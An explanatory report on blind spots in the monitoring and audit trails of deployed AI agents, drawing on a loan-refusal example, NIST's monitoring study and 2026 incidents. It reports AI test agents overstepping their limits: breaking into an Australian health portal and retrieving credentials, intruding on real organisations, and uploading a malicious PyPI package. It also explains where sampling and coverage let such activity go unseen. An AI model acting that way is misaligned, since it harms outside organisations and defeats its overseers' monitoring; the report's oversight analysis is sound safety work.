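# Monitoring Blind Spots and Audit Gaps in Deployed AI Systems

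## What monitoring and audit trails are for

Organisations that use an artificial intelligence (AI) system monitor it and keep an audit trail for different reasons. Monitoring means measuring the system while it is in use, so that staff can notice a fault soon enough to limit the damage. An audit trail is the set of records an organisation keeps so that someone else can later reconstruct and check what happened, who did it and on what authority. These records may be needed months later, if a customer complains or a regulator asks how the system arrived at a particular result.

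Monitoring and audit trails use much of the same data, so they are easy to confuse. But a monitor is useless if it is slow or if nobody responds to it, while an audit trail can be slow to read and still be useful, provided it is complete and nobody has been able to rewrite it unnoticed.

### Agents, harnesses and principals

Much of the current difficulty comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by using tools, memory or other agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes such a system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of actions.

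Engineers often call that software the harness. It is the ordinary program code around a model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for an agent harness. The harness must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; give the model an interface to tools; manage what enters and leaves the model's context (the text the model can take in at one time); and include at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. Testers use the same word for a different tool, the evaluation harness, which runs a model through set tasks and grades it.

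The harness matters for record-keeping because a model by itself only produces text. If an agent looks up a credit score, code in the harness sends the query, receives the reply and passes some or all of it to the model. An organisation can therefore record at that point what went in and what came out. An agent can change files in its environment and entries in its own memory, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on harness design, keeps the audit log and the list of active approvals in separate storage that the agent cannot modify.

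An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. An agent has no authority of its own to refuse a loan or move money, so an investigator who finds that an agent did so must still identify the principal it was acting for.

### A declined loan

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. The agent reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, fetches a credit score from an outside bureau, and asks a second agent to verify the applicant's income. The first agent then declines the loan. Six months later, the applicant and a regulator ask why.

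The bank may hold several kinds of record of that afternoon. A log, which is a time-ordered list of events, might show that the bureau returned a score at 14:02 and that the agent issued a refusal at 14:03. If the agent was handling forty applications at the time, those entries don't show whether the score and the refusal belong to the same person. An execution trace does show this, because it links the records of a single run from the request to the result.

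Even a complete trace of what the agent wrote can mislead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the lending agent could report that it had verified the applicant's income when the second agent had returned an error.

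Under NIST's security glossary, a chronological record of system activities is enough for an *audit log*, but one of the glossary's definitions of *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from its inception to its result. Whether a record is sufficient depends on who is asking and about what, so it can't be judged by the number of events the bank stores. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds human decisions to the requirement. Its audit trail links technical facts, such as model versions and configurations, to approvals, waivers and the people who gave them. The trail is also tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to a record can be detected.

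### Good monitoring without a trail, and the reverse

Suppose first that the bank monitors its lending agent with a dashboard showing the refusal rate, response time and number of failed calls to the credit bureau, and that an engineer is alerted when any of these passes a set level. To save money and protect privacy, the bank keeps the totals but deletes the records of individual runs after thirty days. If refusals doubled, the engineer would know within hours, but the bank could not tell the applicant why it had refused her, because the records of her case no longer exist. This is an audit gap, meaning that the records do not contain, or cannot prove, a fact needed to reconstruct a decision. A note recording a manager's approval of the refusal would also leave a gap if any employee could have added it afterward, because it would not prove that the manager had approved.

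In the reverse arrangement, the bank stores every run in full in an archive that no one can alter, but nobody looks at the archive until someone complains. In March the second agent starts reading annual salaries as two-year totals, so it halves everyone's income. The archive holds each mistaken figure, but the bank doesn't find out until September. It can then reconstruct every wrongful refusal in detail, but it is too late to prevent them. The error was in a blind spot, which is activity that monitoring does not observe, or observes without anyone being able to notice it.

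In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) test a single method for both auditing and monitoring. They write rules of conduct in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. After each step of an AI system's work, a language model labels which relevant events have occurred, and an ordinary program then updates each rule's status. The procedure can run on stored logs, which they call offline auditing, or alongside the live system, which they call runtime monitoring.

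One of their example rules forbids a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. A breach of it happens at a definite moment. An auditor finds the breach in the log afterwards; a live monitor can find it as it happens, and an extended version of the method predicts a breach and replaces the agent's output before any harm follows. Another of their rules says that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, or

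$$\Box(\text{invoice} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{paid}),$$

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Payment tomorrow or next year would satisfy this rule, so no log of finite length can prove a breach. The monitor has no ground for an alarm and the auditor has no ground for a finding until somebody adds a deadline. Plenty of office rules are of this kind ("respond to appeals", "correct errors once known"), and a bank that copies them into a monitoring system word for word will get no alerts from them.

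In their tests, combining a labelling model with the logic detected breaches of these time-dependent rules better than using a language model as the only judge. Small labelling models combined with the logic matched or exceeded much larger models judging alone. The finding applies only to rules that someone can state in the notation. The method also needs a usable log, because the labeller cannot label an authorisation that the harness never recorded.

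### What the records have to answer

For the declined loan, the applicant and the regulator need answers to five questions.

1. What did the system see? The bank needs the documents as the agent received them, the score the bureau returned on that day (it may have changed since) and the second agent's reply.
2. Which version ran? This covers the model, its instructions and settings, and the harness code, for both agents.
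3. Which rule or threshold applied? The bank may have raised its minimum score in the meantime, and today's policy document would then give the wrong reason.
4. Who authorised the action? Someone approved the agent for use, someone set the limits within which it could refuse a loan alone, and the second agent acted on a request that must lead back to the bank.
5. Did a person intervene? An employee may have reviewed the case, overruled the agent or clicked "confirm" without reading.

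The bank cannot make up for missing records by resubmitting the old application. In a report for NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. Neither a second refusal nor an approval would show how the first refusal came about.

Ojewale and colleagues work through a similar invented case, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable. Their investigators need the model version in service at the time, the prompt templates and generation settings, the controls on who received the new version, and the approvals for any emergency fix. They write that in many deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, software-release logs and email threads. This is plausible,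 but they do not count how many deployments it applies to. A second scenario, about an assistant that drafts medical notes, bears on the fifth question. The investigators in that case also want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, since this may indicate that the clinicians barely reviewed them.

These questions matter even when the result is correct. Even if the applicant really was too deeply in debt for the loan, the agent may have refused her because of somebody else's payslip. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it: a tool's output or a false item in memory can influence what an agent does without justifying it. Records that answer all five questions let an outsider check both what influenced a decision and whether the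 evidence supported it, but they do not by themselves show how the model weighed one fact against another.

### NIST's study of monitoring in practice

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest recent account of how organisations monitor AI. Rao and colleagues wrote it at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for AI measurement. They define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection.

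NIST's wording is broader than measuring in order to act. The bank with the unread archive is monitoring its agent under that wording, because the bank collects data. This breadth may explain why one participant in the study asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and why Rao and colleagues list the distinction among their open questions.

They sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples in the last column apply them to the lending agent.

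| Category | NIST's question | What the bank might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How often the extracted income matches the payslip |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Failed or slow calls to the credit bureau |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether applicants understand the refusal letters |
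| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Uploaded documents with hidden instructions for the agent |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Refusals that skipped a required human review |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Changes in who gets credit over several years |

The report has no separate category for audit trails. The closest are compliance and operational monitoring, where the report places the problem of logs fragmented across many machines.

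CAISI staff first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models and asked each for a classification. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures total 216, but the report's appendix gives over 250 participants and its acknowledgements give about 200 external experts, with no explanation for the differences. Meanwhile, the team expanded the literature review to 87 papers by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

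Qualitative work of this kind is good for identifying problems and learning what practitioners call them. If an engineer says that nobody has decided what to do after an alert, that is direct evidence that at least one organisation has this problem. If published papers independently report the same complaint, the problem is unlikely to be limited to that organisation. Such work is useful in a field without settled terms, and NIST's *New Report* announcement offers the categories as a possible common language.

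The study cannot show how common any problem is, or which does the most harm. Attendance at the two smaller workshops was by invitation. At the large one, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and only about 24 as working for computing providers or model hosts (people could choose several roles). Rao and colleagues report that a smaller share of statements concerned operational and compliance monitoring. This could mean that the field neglects both, or equally that few participants had jobs running servers or answering to regulators.

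The number of categories also calls for some caution, because six is a convenient number of headings rather than a finding about monitoring. The three language models were told that approximately six categories should be sufficient, and the finished scheme has six. Rao and colleagues also say that the categories overlap. The models did not dictate the result, however, since staff revised the draft and participants at the large workshop proposed their own categories before seeing it.

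The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. They are also anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether a complaint came from a bank, a laboratory or a ministry. The appendix does not report how often the two reviewers agreed.

The report's age is probably its larger weakness for anyone concerned with agents, since its review stopped at papers released by June 2025. NIST later announced a programme of standards for agents, describing systems that can work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, and manage email. Workshop participants did mention the cost of monitoring "lengthy agentic tasks", but most of the report covers monitoring AI systems in general, with little detail on how to follow one long run from step to step.

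## Activity that nobody observes

Monitoring can only catch trouble in activity that it receives data about. Coverage is the share of activity that it does observe:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{activity that monitoring observes}}{\text{all activity}}$$

The top figure is usually easy to get, since monitoring software can count whatever passes through it. The bottom figure requires a complete list of where the organisation's AI systems run. If the bank in the loan example keeps a spare copy of its lending agent on a test server and forgets to list it, the bank will wrongly report complete coverage. Coverage also depends on the unit of measurement. If an agent makes 99 routine lookups and one transfer of money, and monitoring misses only the transfer, coverage is 99% by number of actions and zero by money moved.

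Anthropic worked from an incomplete list when it reviewed its test runs in 2026. In July, it looked for break-ins in about 141,000 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In August, it found more transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had missed, and one of them recorded a break-in.

### Where coverage falls short

Test systems are easy to leave out of monitoring because they have no customers. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 was an experimental model that OpenAI ran only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company also ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring it attaches to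 released models, because it wanted to measure what the underlying model could do. Staff at both companies could have read the transcripts at any time, but neither company seems to have checked them for intrusions during the runs.

Staff who use AI services through personal accounts create a different gap. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's payslip into a chatbot at home, the bank would want to know but has no record of it. The chatbot's provider does, but has no reason to connect it with the bank. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST named this as a problem: "Not knowing who's using what systems where, including… on personal devices".

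Even when every step of an agent's work is logged, the log entries may belong to different companies. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. The data on those agents' actions is split among several firms that do not share it. The model's provider might hold the prompts and answers, while an identity-checking firm holds the queries it received. Each firm sees only its own part, so a harmful sequence of actions may look ordinary to each of them.

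Some reasons for not sharing are legal. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what information should be shared up and down the supply chain. A developer may therefore have little idea how its customers use its model. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rao and colleagues also cite, found that developers learn this only if the company deploying the model monitors its use, or receives the information from its own customers, and then passes it on.

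Sampling leaves a gap on purpose. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend borrowing from network security, where engineers cut costs by recording, say, one packet of data in every 1,000. This works well for estimating the volume of traffic, but it is a poor way to find rare events. If monitoring records each action with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of recording at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

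$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each action is sampled with probability $p = 1/1000$, there is only a 39% chance that at least one of 500 harmful actions will appear in the sample. Sampling whole runs has the same weakness. Anthropic eventually traced four break-ins to seven test runs. If its staff had read a random 1% of all runs in full, they would have had about a 7% chance of reading at least one of those seven.

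Some business customers buy AI services on zero-retention terms, under which the provider agrees not to keep their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still run an automatic check while it handles a request, but it cannot go back later to look for something it did not know to check for. The customer could keep its own copy, though it may have chosen these terms so that no copies would exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both found their 2026 incidents by searching old transcripts, which they could not have done under zero retention.

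When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot observe what the model does when other people run it on hardware they control. Whoever operates the machine decides what to log, if anything. If the operator rents the machine, the hosting company can measure computing load and network traffic, but it normally cannot see what the model is doing and may have promised its customer not to look.

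### Break-ins that came to light late

Detection lag is the time between an event and when the responsible organisation learns of it. In the Australian case, OpenAI was responsible for the agent and the government agency Services Australia was responsible for the portal, and their lags differ.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved internal files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, places this between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

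OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, about 55 days later. It found the case in a review of past training and evaluation runs, which the company began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told the Australians 29 days later, in an email that reached an address meant for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and noticed the message on the afternoon of 11 September. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported the government's public announcement on 24 September.

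The email arrived 83 days after the intrusion in Australian time. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but this uses the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the email. Services Australia's own detection lag was 84 days, because its staff did not see the email until the day after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also ask why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

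People can also learn that something happened without learning what it was. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its list of what the model had retrieved, as reproduced by IT-Online, included credentials.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by the same Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. On 24 July it identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to detect it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

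In each test, the model had to find secret information hidden on a fictional company's machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, knew this until the review. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic knew that its model had left the test.

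The fourth incident, the one in the overlooked transcripts, happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Together, the two scans found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that those transcripts contain no further cases of the same type. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of trouble, because the first scan would have excluded any transcript with no sign of internet access.

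Less is public about Google's case. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* says that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion this year. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, the head of the monitoring company Coralogix, says that a configuration error had given the agent internet access and that the agent stopped after recognising the mistake. The case was public by late September, but none of these accounts says when Google found out.

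An internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that nobody caught it for two hours.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Others told | Developer's detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (US date) | By 12 August | Government 10 September, public 24 September | About 55 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Victims 27 July, public 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
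| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Public in September | Six to eight months |
| Google, Gemini test | May | Not stated | Public by late September | Unknown |
| Meta, internal agent | March | About two hours later | Not stated | About two hours |

Meta may have noticed the problem quickly because the agent exposed Meta's own data, so the company running the agent also had the most to lose. In the other cases, the damage fell on outsiders, who had no reason to suspect an AI test. The developers had the transcripts, but no complaint prompted them to look. One case is not enough to establish this explanation, and Srikumar and Nguyen do not say how Meta noticed.

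The table probably understates how long such events go unobserved, because it can only include events that somebody has found. OpenAI was still extending its search in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that month that the company was reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025. Any case found from that November will have gone unobserved for most of a year.

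Some of the activity was visible from outside. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched data from a Portuguese web archive and from urlquery.net. The archive can save a page on demand, and someone had used this feature to send requests to government sites and retrieve data. Cable and colleagues found two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data site and one against Library and Archives Canada, as well as aggressive probing of many other sites. They found no case of an agent obtaining information that was not already public.

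These outsiders could see requests in the public archive but not who had sent them. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* notes that the researchers could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI. OpenAI could match a request against its own transcripts, but at the time of that report the company was still investigating the attempt on the Department of Education and had not settled the questions that the archive had prompted.

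### What developers publish about coverage

The figures that developers have released about these reviews are mostly counts and costs. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, "many" non-cybersecurity tests, some training environments and other material. That is a large search, but without a total, readers can't calculate what share of transcripts it covered. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Spending measures effort rather than coverage, since a company with badly organised records might spend more to cover less.

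Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and reports that its new live blocking monitors do so reliably. This is useful to know, but it concerns how well a monitor judges the activity put in front of it. A monitor that catches every break-in it is shown, and that staff have attached to half of the company's runs, will miss the break-ins in the other half. To work out the overall chance of detection, a reader would need both numbers:

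$$P(\text{detected}) = \text{coverage of harmful activity} \times P(\text{detected} \mid \text{observed}).$$

The first factor is the share of harmful activity that is monitored. This could be far lower than the share of all activity that is monitored if the harm is concentrated, as it was in 2026, in test environments that live monitoring does not reach.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring the internal agents that write its code and act on its systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". A roadmap describes what a company plans to build, so it cannot replace a measurement of what the company already observes.

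OpenAI says that it has since added real-time monitoring of models in training, with alarms for unauthorised internet activity. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits the new measures for a warning that reached the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The article does not make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from OpenAI's discovery of it. If they ran from the discovery, they show that OpenAI now reports intrusions faster, which is welcome, but not that it detects them faster.

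### Covering only the riskiest actions

Complete logging is expensive, and a company might reasonably argue that it only needs to monitor the dangerous part. Srikumar and Nguyen make a version of this argument. They propose that companies record a useful selection of events instead of every reasoning step and tool call, and monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. They say companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

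Ranking deployments by risk is better than letting the budget decide, but the 2026 cases show how a ranking can miss dangerous ones. The question that led to the Medicare breach was about public spending on skin medicines, and it would come near the bottom of most risk rankings. Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Srikumar and Nguyen reject sandboxes (sealed-off environments) as a substitute for monitoring, arguing that constraints only deal with failures somebody has predicted. The same objection applies to risk rankings, since whoever draws one up also has to predict where the failures will be.

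Rating individual actions avoids some of this. Assaraf, whose company sells tools for the purpose, would automatically allow an agent's read-only queries within an approved scope, apply tighter checks to reversible changes, and require a person's approval for irreversible ones. A harmless-looking task would still trigger a check if the agent tried to change something important. But software has to observe an action before rating it, so every action still needs at least a brief inspection.

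Anthropic's experience with its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, suggests that a quick check can require little computation. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the more intensive analysis for the small share that the light check flagged. They rightly offer this as an example of tiering, but all traffic was still checked, and only the depth of analysis varied. The example therefore supports examining most activity lightly, but it doesn't support leaving some of it unobserved.

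The dangerous part of agent activity may also no longer be small. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools that let agents act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tools between November 2024 and February 2026. These are shares of tools, not of actions, so they do not measure how much activity would need close monitoring. They do suggest that monitoring only the agents that can change things would now mean monitoring a large share of agents.

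An alarm on the first outside connection would have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's four incidents without anyone having to interpret the models' behaviour, because the tests were meant to be sealed and the models had no legitimate reason to contact the internet. The same alarm is of little use where the work requires internet access. OpenAI's agent, for example, was supposed to consult public websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In such cases monitoring has to distinguish permitted from forbidden requests to the same site. The site itself may also be hard to identify. OpenAI's agents reached some Australian health statistics through third-party browsing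 and download services, so a log of outgoing connections might show only the intermediary.

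## Records that leave out the decision

An organisation can observe everything its AI system does and still be unable to explain one of its decisions. A typical log entry is an event record, which shows that something happened, such as "loan application refused, 14:03". A decision record shows why the system reached that outcome. For the refused loan, it would link the refusal to the facts the system had received, the rule it applied and the other options it had.

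An agent can refuse two applicants for different reasons and leave identical event records. For example, one applicant's credit score might have been too low, while the agent might have refused the other after reading someone else's payslip. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a paper on reconstructing agents' decisions, describes such cases as having matching outputs but different decision mechanisms.

Common logging formats tend to record events without recording how decisions were made. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reviewed more than 25 formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the exchanges with other systems and governance details such as human overrides. For example, OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing activity across software, records the order of events but not the alternatives considered.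 Solozobov made the comparison to justify his own format, and he counted only formats with published field definitions, so a bank might well have built a better one in-house.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, limits decision records to "unsettled" matters, those that people can't decide by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. He thinks an ordinary event log is enough for anything else. That works for fetching a credit score, but it seems too lenient when a bank refuses an applicant for scoring below a fixed minimum, because she can still ask whether the score was really hers and whether the bank used the right minimum.

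### What a decision record has to contain

Suppose the applicant had asked for $15,000. The table lists six items that a record of the refusal would need and, for each, the question that the bank could not answer without it.

| Item | Entry for the declined loan | Question with no answer if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Copies of the payslip and bank statements, the bureau's score, the second agent's reply | Did the agent use this applicant's true details? |
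| Versions | The model, instructions and harness code of both agents | Did a fault that the bank has since fixed affect her case? |
| Score and threshold | 612, against a minimum of 620 | Did she fail the rule in force that day? |
| Alternatives and overrides | Agent ruled out a smaller loan; no employee intervened | Could she have borrowed less, and did a person have a say? |
| Authority | Credit committee's policy letting the agent refuse loans under $20,000 alone | Did anyone allow the agent to make this decision? |
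| Time | Score received 14:02, refusal and record 14:03 | Did the agent have the evidence before it decided? |

The record has to include copies of the inputs. If it holds only a file name and the applicant later uploads a corrected payslip under the same name, the bank will check the decision against a document that the agent never read. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. It describes such an action as covered but not recoverable, and proposes a separate measure for each property. Action Coverage Rate concerns whether actions appear in the records at all, so a bank could score perfectly on it and still have very little to show a regulator. Record Fidelity concerns whether the entries have enough detail for someone to reconstruct the actions.

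A record of the version matters most once somebody finds a fault, such as the second agent's halving of incomes from March to September. If the bank had introduced the faulty version branch by branch, it could not tell from an application's date whether the fault had affected that application, and it would have to reopen every case from those months.

A score is of little use without its threshold. If the bank kept the score of 612 but not the threshold of 620, it could not tell whether the applicant was refused because of the score or for some other reason.

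*Brain API* (2026), which proposes software for controlling agents, compares two kinds of record using six questions that an auditor might ask. The software's own decision records contained answers to all six. A conventional admission log, which holds one proposed action and one verdict, contained answers to two. It had no information on the alternatives to that action, on which capability the system chose from several, or on whether anyone could reproduce the decision. The comparison is more an illustration than a test, because the software's designers chose the questions and such a log lacks this information almost by definition.

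A record that an employee clicked "approve" is also weak evidence of an override or a review. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), the record of a human decision includes the person, the authority they claimed, the policy version and a fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) of the decision record as they saw it. In its example, an approver saw three exceptions to the usual rules, so if a fourth turns up later, software can tell that the approval didn't cover it. The same design labels details extracted from documents as facts and an agent's conclusions as assertions. The lending agent's claim to have verified someone's income would be an assertion, so an investigator would know to look for the evidence behind it.

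Without the entry on authority, the bank could show that the refusal followed from its rules, but it could not show that anyone had allowed an agent to apply those rules without a loan officer.

A record's timestamp establishes the order of events and helps a reader judge whether the bank wrote the record when it decided or after the complaint arrived. Brandes takes this point from US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and treat reasons supplied later with suspicion. His software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. As he admits, a timestamp is only another statement in the record, so it needs its own protection against later alteration.

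Brandes's own list has ten questions. He justifies each by asking whether, without it, a reader could still explain the decision, know its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Most correspond to something in the table. The additions include what the decision does not establish and where someone can challenge it. In the applicant's case, the record might state that the refusal applies only to this loan under this policy, and name the office that hears complaints.

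### Forms with empty answers

A format with all the right fields does not guarantee useful answers. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran the standard structure check on them. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, whose defects included blank answers and rules citing evidence that the record didn't contain. Brandes chose the defects himself, so these numbers measure only the check's performance, not the quality of real archives.

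Brandes also looked at real records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and a public database collects these statements. Brandes drew 25 of them, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading this was true of 24. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but there was no second human coder, so the exact count is uncertain. Still, most of the statements did not explain how the rule applied to the facts, even though the platforms had a legal duty to give reasons and a form to put them in.

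The evidence for AI agents is thinner. In a pilot study, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Solozobov tested sample traces in six formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, for seven properties of a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, equivalent to three and six of the seven properties. The agent's reasoning was the only gap common across the formats. Each format had a single worked example, written to demonstrate his software, and one person did the classification, so real deployments could score higher or lower.

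Checklists for practitioners have gaps too. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, covers inputs, outputs, model versions, times and human intervention. It has no separate entry for the options the system rejected or for who authorised it to decide. It does include the model's reasoning, but a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision.

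### Why running the system again does not help

Resubmitting an old case cannot show how the first decision came about, and it may give a different result, by chance or because the system has changed.

Chance enters through the way language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and software then picks one at random with probability

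$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and one different token early on can send the rest of the answer in another direction. Suppose the agent refuses applications like this one 70% of the time. A single re-run would approve the loan in three cases out of ten, even if nothing had changed since the original refusal. A thousand re-runs would give the bank a good estimate of the 70%. That would be worth knowing, since it would show that luck played a part in the applicant's refusal, but it wouldn't reveal what the agent relied on that afternoon.

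Lowering the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model itself may have changed. If the bank rents its model over the internet, the provider can update the model without changing the name the bank uses to call it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that choosing someone else's model creates dependencies that can change over time. They recommend recording the exact version or release identifier and the channel through which the organisation obtained the model. If the provider has since withdrawn that version, the bank can still identify it from the record but can't rerun it.

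The data will probably have changed too. The credit bureau may return a different score, and the agent may search a newer collection of bank policies. The bank's staff may also have edited the agent's instructions, for example to count overtime as income. Ojewale and colleagues propose putting version numbers on the instructions, searchable document collections, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed each and when.

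Re-running is better suited to experiments. The bank could submit the application many times with the correct payslip and many times with the wrong one, then compare the refusal rates. The difference would show how much the payslip affects the system's decisions in general, which may support or weaken an explanation of the original refusal.

Replaying a record is more useful than calling the model again. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, a replay rebuilds the state of a case from its starting point and the ordered log, without new calls to the model or any outside source. It uses the answers the model gave at the time, so an investigator can see what information the agent had at each step.

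*Brain API* reports that its records were enough to re-derive 10 out of 10 choices by finding the top-ranked option that had passed the policy checks. The auditor can do this without the policies or the original inputs, but the check cannot detect errors in those inputs. If the lending agent had ranked its options using half the applicant's real income, the re-derivation would still succeed and confirm the wrong refusal. Brandes proposes that each record state whether anyone can re-derive the decision and which parts, such as a reviewer's judgement, nobody can repeat.

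### The missing files in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could use a file's contents without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. He describes the fault in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

A security team searching the log for everyone who had seen that file would have missed this access, with no sign that anything was missing. The team might then have wrongly cleared an employee who took confidential information to a competitor. Korman found the fault by chance, when he was testing a product that relied on the log and noticed that the entries were unreliable. Ordinary users may therefore have caused the same gap by accident.

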